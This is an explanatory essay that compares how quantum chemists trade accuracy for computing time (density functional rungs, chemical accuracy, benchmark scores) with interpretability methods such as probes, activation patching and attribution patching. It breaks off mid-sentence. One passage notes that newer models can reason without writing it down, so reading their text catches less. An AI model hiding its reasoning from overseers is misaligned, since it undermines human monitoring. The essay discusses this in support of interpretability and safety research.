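# Cost and accuracy in interpretability methods: lessons from quantum chemistry

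## Why both fields trade accuracy for computing time

Quantum chemistry calculates the properties of molecules from the laws of quantum mechanics. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and most other current AI systems. In both fields, the calculation a researcher would most like to run usually takes too much computing time, so the researcher runs a faster one and then has to judge how far off its answer may be. Chemists have worked on that judgement for decades and have fairly settled methods for it, while interpretability researchers have fewer.

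### What chemists compute, and what an exact answer costs

For any fixed arrangement of a molecule's nuclei, the electrons have a lowest possible energy. That energy changes when the nuclei move, so the energies of all possible arrangements form a kind of landscape. Jones (2025), in *Density Functional Theory for the Sceptical*, explains that the lowest point corresponds to the molecule's stable structure and that paths between low points correspond to chemical reactions. A reaction's barrier is the height it has to climb along the easiest path. Chemists mostly want energy differences, either between reactants and products or between a starting structure and the top of the barrier. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, list among their uses predicting whether a reaction will proceed, whether a candidate drug will bind to its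 protein, and whether a material is suitable for carbon capture.

The energy comes from the Schrödinger equation, published in 1926. For fixed nuclei, the equation includes the electrons' kinetic energy, their attraction to the nuclei, the repulsion between nuclei and the repulsion between electrons. This last term makes the equation hard to solve because it ties each electron's behaviour to that of all the others. The physicist Paul Dirac, whom Jones quotes, wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were known but that the equations were "much too complicated to be soluble", and he called for approximate methods.

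To put the problem on a computer, a chemist chooses a finite set of $M$ orbitals, each of which can hold one electron, and writes the joint state of $N$ electrons as a weighted mixture of every way of placing them. There are $\binom{M}{N}$ placements. For 12 electrons in 100 orbitals that comes to about $10^{15}$, and two more electrons would multiply the number by 42. Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, solved the 12-electron problem for a single magnesium atom, which took 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer 8.6 hours. The previous record, which *Go Green* (2024) describes, was for propane, a molecule of eleven atoms, with a minimal set of orbitals, and took 256 nodes 113.6 hours. Even these answers are exact only within the chosen orbitals, and a larger set would bring them closer to reality but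 take far more computing time.

The computing time for an exact solution grows exponentially in general, but there are exceptions. Chin, Motta and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial-time exact diagonalization via sparse guided eigenwalks*, proved that it grows only as a power of the system's size if just a small, fixed number of placements have nonzero weight and the chemist knows one of them at the start. They add that the exponent rises with the number of these placements, so the algorithm may not be practical in realistic settings.

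Most chemists give up computing the exact state and use density functional theory (DFT), which works from the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. An exact formula for the energy in terms of the density exists in principle, but nobody knows one part of it, so chemists approximate that part with formulas called density functionals. Computing time for the faster functionals grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the molecule multiplies the time by about eight. Luise and colleagues put the number of functionals in the hundreds. Chemists sort them into classes called rungs and check them against slower approximations such as CCSD(T).

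### Why one kilocalorie per mole matters

The usual target for all these methods is chemical accuracy, an error of at most 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). *Combining Machine Learning and Computational Chemistry for Predictive Insights Into Chemical Systems* (2021) links this figure to calorimetry, the laboratory measurement of heat, where standard experiments have error bars of about that size.

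Reaction rates give a more practical reason to care. According to the Arrhenius equation the rate of a reaction is proportional to $e^{-E_a/RT}$, where $E_a$ is the barrier, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. At room temperature $RT$ is about 0.592 kcal/mol. If a method puts the barrier too low by $\Delta E$, the predicted rate is too high by a factor of $e^{\Delta E/RT}$. That factor reaches 10 when

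$$\Delta E = 0.592 \times \ln 10 \approx 1.36 \text{ kcal/mol},$$

which is the figure that Motta and Rice (2021), in *Emerging quantum computing algorithms for quantum chemistry*, give. So an error of about 1.4 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate tenfold.

The same formula turns an error of 1 kcal/mol into a factor of 5.4, so even a chemically accurate barrier can give a rate that is wrong by that much. For two long-popular functionals, *Combining Machine Learning and Computational Chemistry for Predictive Insights Into Chemical Systems* gives a rule of thumb of 2 to 4 kcal/mol for errors in energy differences between similar systems, with somewhat larger errors for barriers. An error of 2 kcal/mol in a barrier would put the rate off by a factor of about 30, and an error of 4 by more than 800.

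The target is a convention and does not suit every question. Some molecules can pack into several different crystals with different physical properties. Motta and Rice note that the energies of these crystals typically lie within 0.5 kcal/mol of each other, so a chemically accurate method could still predict the wrong one.

### What interpretability researchers measure

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. A neuron is one position in such a list. Most language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Components are the parts of a network whose effect a researcher can measure, including neurons, attention heads and the connections between them. A circuit is a small set of components that, according to the researchers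 who propose it, carries out a given behaviour.

Anyone with full access to a network can read every activation exactly, whereas chemists have no such access to electrons. Finding out what the activations do is harder. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider a language model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher can collect activations from prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about refusal, but the network may not use it. Something else encoded in an earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusal.

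Probes can succeed even on a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on the activations of a language model with random weights classified film reviews as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy.

To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene: change some activations while the network runs, leave the rest of the computation alone, and see whether the output changes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of a component $z$ on an input $x$ as

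$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)).$$

Here $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a refusal, $z_1$ is the component's value without intervention, and $z_2$ is the value the researcher replaces it with. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs or, in activation patching, the value from a different input. As Joshi and colleagues explain, a positive result for refusal shows that intervening on this component changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the component is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

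Individual neurons often do not correspond to anything a person can name, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. A good fit shows that the features describe the activations compactly, but it does not show whether the network's behaviour depends on them or whether a different set would fit as well.

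Interventions take computing time because each one needs a run of the network. Testing 10,000 components on 1,000 prompts each takes ten million runs, which makes an estimate that needs fewer runs attractive. Networks also often contain redundant pathways, so switching off one component changes nothing because others compensate. A researcher who tests components one at a time will miss this redundancy, but testing combinations takes far more runs, because $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets. With 300 components there are about $10^{90}$ subsets, and testing them all is as infeasible as listing every placement of the electrons in a large molecule.

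Safety work now depends on these measurements. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining network mechanisms, towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), explain it as a choice to work directly on practical problems and measure progress by results.

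### Three sources of error

Statisticians call the exact quantity a method is meant to estimate its estimand. The term makes it easier to distinguish three ways a number can be misleading, all of which occur in both fields.

The method may only approximate the quantity it is meant to estimate. A density functional gives an energy near the exact one, and a fast estimate of a component's effect gives a number near the result of actually intervening on that component. More computing time usually reduces this error.

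The data are also a finite sample. A chemist who tests a functional on a few hundred molecules wants to know how accurate it will be on a new molecule. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who averages an effect over a few hundred prompts wants to know how large it will be on a new prompt. Even a perfect method would leave the error from sampling, which can be reduced by using more data or more varied data.

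More computing time or data won't help if the quantity being estimated doesn't answer the question. A chemist can compute the energy of an isolated molecule very precisely even though the reaction of interest takes place in a solvent, which can lower the reaction's energy barrier. Similarly, a researcher can measure very precisely how well a probe detects refusal when the question was what causes refusal.

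Motta and Rice object that part of the quantum computing literature uses "chemical accuracy" to mean agreement within 1 kcal/mol with the exact answer in a fixed set of orbitals. They would call this "algorithmic accuracy" and reserve "chemical accuracy" for agreement with experiment. A result can meet the first standard and still be far from the second. *Combining Machine Learning and Computational Chemistry for Predictive Insights Into Chemical Systems* gives an example in which two methods agree to within about a quarter of a kcal/mol, but both miss the experimental value by nearly 5 kcal/mol.

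*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four problems in interpretability. Three roughly match the errors above: estimation error, explanations that fit the system poorly, and a mismatch between the quantity and the claim. The fourth is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well. It has no real counterpart in calculating a molecule's lowest energy.

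### An exact answer in one field only

The Schrödinger equation for a given set of nuclei and electrons has one lowest energy, so chemists can disagree about how to approximate it while agreeing on what they are approximating. If two methods give different values, at least one is wrong, even when finding out which would take too much computing time.

Interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of a correct explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses one proposal, which requires a valid explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions. These requirements are sensible, but more than one explanation may meet them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can meet strict causal criteria. These explanations predicted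 the behaviour and agreed with the network's internal states, but described different algorithms. The evidence comes from toy networks small enough to search exhaustively. Large networks have far more candidate explanations, so the problem is probably at least as bad there.

Interpretability also lacks accepted metrics for quality, which the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists among the field's main challenges. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined a small, hand-picked sample of 10 papers. None had a section on the assumptions under which its measurements would establish its causal claims. A second audit, of 30 papers, had broadly similar results, though some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

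One reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation and should judge an explanation by whether it helps with a particular task. Google DeepMind holds a similar position. Joshi and colleagues don't oppose it, but they point out that success on a measurable proxy doesn't show when that success will carry over to new conditions. Researchers usually need to know this to support a safety claim.

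The contrast with chemistry is also only partial. Once a researcher has fixed the input, the output measure and the replacement value, one extra run of the network gives the exact effect of a single component. In that respect interpretability is better off than chemistry, where the exact number is out of reach for nearly every molecule of interest. But researchers do not agree on whether a circuit assembled from many such effects is the explanation.

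The comparison between the fields is an analogy, so each part of it has to be tested separately. Chemists' method of tabulating errors needs only a reference value, which is the number treated as correct in a test. The effects of single components have a reference value, but nobody has yet agreed on what it would be for whole explanations.

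## The ladder of density functionals

Chemists sort density functionals into rungs by the kinds of ingredients in their formulas. The physicists John Perdew and Karla Schmidt proposed the standard scheme in 2001 and named it Jacob's ladder, after the biblical dream of a ladder reaching heaven. The bottom of the ladder is an approximation too crude for most chemistry, and *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025) calls the top the "Heaven of Chemical Accuracy". Each of the five rungs in between allows one more kind of ingredient in the formula, which usually increases the computing time.

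### The unknown part of the energy

In 1965 Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham split the energy of a system with electron density $n$ into four parts:

$$E[n] = T_s[n] + \int v(\mathbf{r})\,n(\mathbf{r})\,d\mathbf{r} + U[n] + E_{xc}[n].$$

$T_s$ is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones. The integral is the energy of the electrons' attraction to the nuclei, and $U$ is the repulsion energy the electrons would have if they were a smooth cloud of charge. A computer can calculate all three. The rest of the energy is $E_{xc}$, the exchange-correlation energy, which density functionals approximate.

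*Predictive Power of the Exact Constraints and Appropriate Norms* (Kaplan, Levy and Perdew, 2022) lists the effects that $E_{xc}$ has to account for. An electron doesn't repel itself, but $U$ includes that self-repulsion, so $E_{xc}$ has to cancel it. Electrons of the same spin stay apart even without repulsion, an effect called exchange. Repulsion keeps any two electrons further apart, which is called correlation. Together these effects make up a small part of an atom's total energy but provide most of the binding between atoms. Setting $E_{xc}$ to zero gives the Hartree approximation, at the bottom of the ladder.

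### What each rung adds

The first rung is the local density approximation (LDA), which uses only the electron density at each point. It treats each point in a molecule as part of a uniform electron gas with that density, a system whose energy physicists have known almost exactly since a 1980 simulation. LDA roughly halves the average error in the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms, compared with methods that include exchange but leave out correlation. Its average error on one set of six molecules is still 74 kcal/mol, mostly because it binds atoms together too strongly.

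The density in a molecule is far from uniform, so the generalised gradient approximation (GGA) on the second rung adds the gradient $\nabla n$, which measures how steeply the density changes. PBE, a GGA from 1996, reduces the error on those six molecules to 13 kcal/mol. But no GGA can satisfy all the known properties of the exact functional, so its designer has to choose between them. Some GGAs, such as BLYP, suit molecules, and others suit solids.

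Functionals on the third rung, called meta-GGAs, can avoid part of that choice. They usually add the kinetic energy density $\tau$, which depends on how sharply the imaginary electrons' orbitals vary at each point. Where there is only one electron, $\tau$ equals $|\nabla n|^2/8n$. This equality can be used to set correlation to zero there, since a lone electron has no other electron to correlate with. Tao, Perdew and colleagues used $\tau$ to build a functional that is correct in certain limits, both for densities of one or two electrons and for slowly varying densities, and it describes molecules and solids well. A later meta-GGA, SCAN, is among the few functionals that make ordinary ice less dense than liquid water. PBE and BLYP wrongly make ice denser, as does PBE0, which is one rung above SCAN.

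The fourth rung repairs the self-repulsion left over from $U$. On the lower rungs the approximate exchange doesn't cancel it completely, and as a result charge spreads out too much when bonds stretch. At the top of a reaction barrier some bonds are half broken, so the barrier tends to come out too low. Hybrid functionals replace a fraction $a$ of the approximate exchange with exact exchange, calculated from the occupied orbitals:

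$$E_{xc}^{\text{hybrid}} = E_{xc}^{\text{approx}} + a\left(E_x^{\text{exact}} - E_x^{\text{approx}}\right).$$

PBE0 is PBE with $a = 0.25$. Kaplan and colleagues report that this change cuts the average error on a standard set of 76 barriers from 9.06 to 3.99 kcal/mol. But no value of $a$ is right for every system. Exact exchange at long range is wrong for metals, and hybrids exaggerate the magnetism of iron and nickel even more than SCAN does.

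Formulas on the fifth rung may also use the unoccupied orbitals, which the equations produce but no electrons fill. These orbitals help describe how electrons avoid each other at a distance, including the weak attraction between separate molecules that the lower rungs mostly miss. Chemists often add a separate correction for this attraction to lower-rung functionals, indicated by endings such as "-D4" and "-V" in their names. The most common fifth-rung functionals are double hybrids, which mix in some correlation from perturbation theory as well as exact exchange. Another fifth-rung method, the random phase approximation, takes far more computation than a GGA and is generally no more accurate for the energies needed to pull molecules apart.

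According to *Contemporary DFT* (Brémond, Pérez-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025), computing time formally grows with system size $N$ as $N^3$ on the first three rungs, $N^4$ for hybrids and $N^5$ for double hybrids. At these rates, doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the time by 16 for a hybrid and by 32 for a double hybrid. These rates are upper limits more than forecasts, because programmers have found many shortcuts. *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)* (Liang and Head-Gordon, 2025) notes that with modern algorithms the perturbation step of a double hybrid often runs faster than the rest of the calculation.

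### Exact constraints or fitted parameters

Each rung specifies which quantities a functional can use, but not the formula that combines them. Designers choose that formula in two main ways, and most functionals draw on both to some degree.

One is to use properties that theorists have proved the exact functional must have, even though nobody can write it down. Kaplan and colleagues count about twenty of these properties, called exact constraints, and a formula on the first three rungs can satisfy at most 17. One constraint is that squeezing the density uniformly by a factor $\gamma$, so that $n_\gamma(\mathbf{r}) = \gamma^3 n(\gamma\mathbf{r})$, must multiply the exchange energy by exactly $\gamma$. LDA exchange has the form $-C\int n^{4/3}\,d\mathbf{r}$. Squeezing multiplies $n^{4/3}$ by $\gamma^4$ and the volume by $\gamma^{-3}$, which gives $\gamma$ as required. Any other power of the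 density would fail. PBE and SCAN come from this kind of reasoning, with checks against simple systems such as the uniform gas and single atoms.

The other way is to write a flexible formula and adjust its parameters until it reproduces known energies of molecules. B3LYP, long the most popular hybrid, has three fitted mixing parameters. The recent CF22D was fitted by machine learning and has more than fifty.

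Perdew, who helped design PBE and SCAN, has argued for constraints for decades, for instance with Ruzsinszky and colleagues in *Prescription for the design and selection of density functional approximations* (2005). He argues that constraints hold for every system, including those unlike the molecules used to fit a functional. In ordinary molecules, errors in approximate exchange and approximate correlation partly cancel. A fit to such molecules relies on this cancellation, which may not carry over to molecules of a different kind.

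Kaplan and colleagues support this by comparing BLYP, which they class as fitted, with PBE. On ordinary small molecules, BLYP has an average error of 4.7 kcal/mol and PBE 8.6. On 43 artificial molecules, built to be unlike anything that guided a functional's design, BLYP's error is 58.3 and PBE's is 22.8. But BLYP is a questionable example because, according to Brémond and colleagues, Axel Becke fitted the parameter in its exchange part to atoms, not molecules. Becke has since taken a middle position, that designers should fit only the few parameters whose values they could also estimate independently from theory.

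### The ladder against 8,377 reference values

Liang and Head-Gordon's database makes a broad test of the ladder possible. It contains 8,377 reference values, mostly energy differences, in 137 sets, and they ran 29 functionals on it. They couldn't simply average the errors, because a typical error is well under 1 kcal/mol for weakly bound pairs of molecules and over 10 for some of the artificial molecules. So they divided each functional's error on a set by a standard error for that set:

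$$\text{normalized error ratio} = \frac{\text{functional's mean absolute error on the set}}{\text{mean of the 2nd, 3rd and 4th lowest errors among the hybrids}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means a functional is as accurate as good hybrids, and a lower ratio is better. The best hybrid on each set was left out in case it had been overfitted to that set. The overall score is the average ratio over all 137 sets.

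Multiplying a ratio by the standard error converts it back to an average error. On the largest set of barriers, with 876 entries, the standard error is 1.61 kcal/mol. The hybrid ωB97M-V has a ratio of 0.85 there, so its average error is about 1.4 kcal/mol, which changes the predicted reaction rate by a factor of ten. revPBE, the best GGA overall, has a ratio of 6.40 and an average error of 10.3 kcal/mol, which changes the predicted rate by a factor of more than ten million.

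| Class | Rung | Formal cost | Number tested | Best functional | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local density (LDA) | 1 | $N^3$ | 1 | SPW92 | 12.25 | 12.25 |
| Gradient (GGA) | 2 | $N^3$ | 6 | revPBE-D4 | 3.18 | 4.76 |
| Meta-gradient (meta-GGA) | 3 | $N^3$ | 6 | B97M-V | 1.75 | 4.39 |
| Hybrid gradient | 4 | $N^4$ | 5 | ωB97X-V | 1.31 | 2.27 |
| Hybrid meta-gradient | 4 | $N^4$ | 9 | ωB97M-V | 1.08 | 2.80 |
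| Double hybrid | 5 | $N^5$ | 2 | ωB97M(2) | 0.79 | 1.52 |

The best score falls at every step of the ladder, as expected. The biggest gains come early. From LDA through GGAs to meta-GGAs, the best score drops from 12.25 to 1.75 while the formal scaling stays at $N^3$.

Fitted functionals from one family, which Head-Gordon helped to develop, lead the four best classes. Their design approach stays much the same while the ingredients change, which makes the climb easier to interpret. Adding exact exchange to B97M-V's ingredients lowers the score from 1.75 to 1.08, and adding unoccupied orbitals lowers it further to 0.79. The constraint-built functionals improve less steadily. Going from PBE to the meta-GGA r2SCAN, a revision of SCAN, improves the score from 3.65 to 2.61. But adding exact exchange to each gives PBE0, which scores 2.27, and r2SCAN0, which scores 2.31, so r2SCAN's advantage disappears.

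This database also includes the artificial molecules, and the results on them only partly support the case for constraints. Among meta-GGAs, r2SCAN has a ratio of 1.17 on these molecules and the fitted B97M-V has 3.07, as expected from Perdew's argument. But ωB97M-V, which is also fitted, is close to r2SCAN at 1.28, and CF22D has the lowest ratio of the ten functionals with published details, at 0.71. A heavily fitted functional can evidently do well on strange molecules, at least when it has ingredients from a higher rung and varied training data.

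### Where the order breaks down

The best functionals in one class can beat the worst in a class that requires more computation. B97M-V, at 1.75, beats 11 of the 14 hybrids, including B3LYP at 2.03, although hybrids formally require more computation. On barriers alone, the more relevant measure for reaction rates, it scores 2.59 and beats only two hybrids, B3LYP and PBE0. Much of its high overall rank comes from weak attractions between molecules, which make up about a third of the 137 sets and where it scores 1.18.

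The double hybrid revDSD-PBEP86-D4 scores 1.52, worse than the three best hybrids. Liang and Head-Gordon trace much of this to spin contamination, in which a calculation gives electrons of opposite spin different orbitals and produces a state with the wrong total spin. For a cluster of three benzoquinone molecules, this caused an error of about 20 kcal/mol, compared with less than 0.1 for PBE0. The double hybrid was more accurate than PBE0 in 78% of the 5,447 reactions where neither functional had spin contamination, but in only 38% of those where the double hybrid alone had it.

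The scoring also contributes, because an average of ratios can depend heavily on a few bad cases. On a set of seven C60 cage energies, revDSD-PBEP86-D4 has a ratio of 18.43, and on the set containing the benzoquinone cluster it has a ratio of 16.32. Without these two of the 137 sets, its overall score would be about 1.3 instead of 1.52, which still wouldn't put it ahead of ωB97M-V.

ωB97M-V leads its class overall and is weak for electric-field properties, such as how far a molecule's charge shifts when a field pulls on it. It scores 1.81 there, against 1.04 for the simpler hybrid ωB97X-V. Liang and Head-Gordon suspect that ωB97M-V is overfitted to energies. For vibrational frequencies the best hybrid is PBE0, at 0.72, and r2SCAN at 1.03 beats most hybrids, although this category rests on a single set of weakly bound pairs. An earlier and wider test by Head-Gordon's group put B3LYP first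 for frequencies.

### Better energies from worse densities

A functional yields an electron density as well as an energy. In *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017) examined whether densities had improved along with energies. They used 128 functionals to compute densities for 14 atoms and ions, then compared the densities, their gradients and their second derivatives with results from coupled cluster theory, a computationally demanding reference method. Newer functionals gave better densities until the early 2000s. After that, densities got worse while published errors in energy kept falling.

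*Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends* (2017), a release from Medvedev's institute, attributed the problem to fitting. Functionals derived from theory gave the best densities, while the worst came from functionals older than 1985 and newer ones with around 20 parameters tuned to energies and geometries. Since the exact energy comes from the exact density, the team took good energies from bad densities as a sign of a fault within the functional. The finding may still be right, but it came partly from the constraint camp, since Perdew was a co-author.

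The chemist Kasper Kepp replied within weeks, in *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path* (2017). Kepp argued that the result depended on very compact, highly charged ions that have little to do with chemistry. The functionals that had got worse came from one research group, while other recent ones did well. Medvedev's team had also compared density errors in these ions with energy errors in different systems, so they hadn't shown good energies and bad densities for the same systems.

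Sim, Song and Burke (2018) made a more general objection in *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT*. An energy error is one number, but a density is a function, and there are endless ways to reduce its error to one number. Their example was M11, a fitted functional that ranks poorly by Medvedev's measures. In a helium atom, M11's density crosses the exact one at six distances from the nucleus. If the error is measured only at those distances, M11 has zero error and beats all 127 other functionals. This measure is deliberately silly, but it shows that the ranking depends on the choice of measure.

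Their alternative is to measure a density error by its effect on the energy. Write $\tilde{E}$ and $\tilde{n}$ for the approximate functional and the density it produces, and $E$ and $n$ for the exact ones. Then the total error splits in two:

$$\tilde{E}[\tilde{n}] - E[n] = \underbrace{\tilde{E}[n] - E[n]}_{\text{functional error}} + \underbrace{\tilde{E}[\tilde{n}] - \tilde{E}[n]}_{\text{density-driven error}}.$$

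The functional error would remain even if the density were exact. For the energy needed to remove an electron from helium, PBE's error is −2.9 kcal/mol, with −3.2 from the functional and +0.3 from the density. For the energy released when a hydrogen atom gains an electron, PBE's error is 6.5 kcal/mol, and 5.0 of that comes from the density.

Sim and colleagues report that the functional error dominates in all of Medvedev's atoms and ions, and by this measure they found no evidence that fitted functionals have worse densities. In their own small table, however, the density-driven error for helium is −0.7 kcal/mol with PBE and −3.9 with the fitted MN15. The MN15 value is not negligible, though MN15's functional error is larger, at −7.1. Medvedev's team had also dropped negative ions from the study after Perdew pointed out that they were unsuitable for the test, and negative ions are among the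 systems where Sim and colleagues find that density errors do affect the energy.

Reaction barriers are another case where much of the error may come from the density rather than the functional's formula. PBE's average error on the 76 barriers falls from 8.6 to 4.0 kcal/mol when its formula is applied to the density from Hartree-Fock theory, an older method with exact exchange and no correlation. That is about as good as PBE0, though some of the improvement could come from errors that happen to cancel. *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026) separates formula errors from density errors in solids, where densities may behave differently.

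Liang and Head-Gordon cite the dispute as a reason GSCDB137 includes dipole moments and other properties that depend directly on the density. Their results don't divide neatly into constraint-built and fitted functionals. ωB97M-V and CF22D do badly on the electric-field sets, which fits Medvedev's warning. But the heavily fitted M06-2X has the lowest score of all 29 functionals, 1.02, while the constraint-built PBE0 scores 1.57. Medvedev and colleagues were right that good energies don't guarantee good densities, but the blanket case against fitting looks too strong.

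### Why a higher rung can be worse

The best possible hybrid is at least as good as the best possible meta-GGA, because a hybrid built on a meta-GGA reduces to that meta-GGA when $a = 0$. But chemists have only the hybrids that people have written down, and the definition of a rung doesn't guarantee that those are any good. *Progress in Time-Dependent Density-Functional Theory* (2011) describes greater accuracy on higher rungs as a general tendency without a guarantee, and adds that users need to be able to move to a lower rung when a calculation becomes too computationally demanding. *Semi-Local Exchange-Correlation Approximations in Density Functional Theory* (2026) likewise warns that a higher rung is not systematically better.

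The ladder ranks functionals by their ingredients and, roughly, by computing time. A chemist with a large molecule can use it to rule out functionals that would take too long to run, but needs test results for the property in question to choose among the rest. On the first three rungs, B97M-V is the best choice for barriers, while r2SCAN is better for electric-field properties (2.18 against 2.71). Interpretability researchers could sort their methods by ingredients and computing time in much the same way, but they would still need reference values to find out which are accurate.

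## Exact and approximate ways to measure what a network component does

Interpretability's closest equivalent to the chemists' ladder is a group of methods that score each connection in a network by its effect on a behaviour. Activation patching measures this effect exactly, but takes too long to run on every connection. The other methods estimate the effect from gradients in a small fraction of the computing time.

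### Activation patching

A common test task uses prompts like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". The output measure is the logit difference, the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The corrupted input changes the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", so the prompt no longer indicates which of the first two names should come next. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones.

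To find out how much one component contributes to this difference, a researcher runs the network on the corrupted prompt and stores the component's activation. The researcher then runs the network on the clean prompt, puts the stored activation in place of the component's own, and lets all later layers recompute. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score of a component or connection $e$ as

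$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x)).$$

$M_e(x)$ is the activation of $e$ on input $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is the output measure on input $x$ when $e$ has activation $m$. Apart from its sign, $S$ is the effect that Mueller and colleagues define. For a whole task, the estimand is the average of $S$ over all pairs of prompts the task could include.

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. A connection is one term in such a sum, so a researcher can replace what one attention head passes to another without changing what it passes to the rest. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections among its attention heads and MLPs, the blocks of neurons that follow the heads in each layer.

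Méloux and colleagues put the cost of scoring all of them at

$$2 \times \text{connections} \times \text{samples}$$

forward passes, where a forward pass is one ordinary run of the network. With 1,000 pairs of prompts that makes about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small. The clean run is the same for every connection, so storing its result would save about half of them. Larger networks have more connections and also take longer to run, so the cost grows for both reasons.

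### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a linear estimate. Let $M(e)$ be the output measure as a function of one activation $e$, with the rest of the network running on the clean prompt. A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

$$M(e_{\text{corr}}) = M(e_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial e}\right|_{\text{clean}} + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

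If the higher-order terms are small, the effect of patching is roughly

$$\hat{S}(e) = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial e}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

This is fast because one backward pass, the calculation used in training networks, gives the derivative for every activation. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the activations. For 1,000 pairs, the method needs 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes instead of 65 million forward passes.

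Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* to score connections and build circuits from the highest-scoring ones, which they called edge attribution patching (EAP). For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, EAP multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. This works because $u$'s output is one term in the sum that forms $v$'s input, so a change in that output changes the input by the same amount.

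The estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact scores in a small network that completes Python documentation. The two were weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were typically about double the exact scores. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the same comparison, layer by layer, in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$, with the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. So good results on one network are weak evidence that the method will work on another.

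### When the gradient is nearly flat

A function of one variable shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose the output is

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}},$$

an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The activation $a$ is 6 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of 0.498. But the curve is almost flat at $a = 6$, with a slope of only 0.0025. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the distance of 6 and predicts a change of 0.015, about 3% of the true effect.

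This happens in real networks because attention works similarly. If a head divides its attention between two words, one word's share is $\sigma(a)$, where $a$ is the difference between the words' attention scores. The head is saturated when nearly all its attention is on one word. A small change in the scores then has almost no effect on the attention, but a large one can shift it to the other word. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is about 7 for a weight of 0.001.

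János Kramár and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, identified saturation as one cause of false negatives, which are components that have a large effect but that attribution patching scores near zero. Their fix for queries and keys, the vectors that a head multiplies together to get its attention scores, recalculates the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key. It uses the gradient only for the effect of those weights on the output. If $a$ is an attention score, as above, the corrected estimate is 0.498. The fix doesn't require an extra run of the whole network.

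False negatives can also come from cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the 0.8 decrease as 1.0, the estimated total is zero. To guard against this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In this example, blocking the layer with the negative path gives an estimate of 1.0, so the average is no longer zero. Blocking any other layer still gives zero, so in a network with 12 layers the average would be less than 0.1, compared with a true effect of 0.2. The average is therefore better for flagging components than for measuring their effects. AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical bound on how large the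 missed effects could be.

Curvature can cause errors in the other direction too. Syed and colleagues looked at a connection whose estimate was far too high and found that the output changed quickly near the clean activation and then levelled off. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects for curvature by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion,

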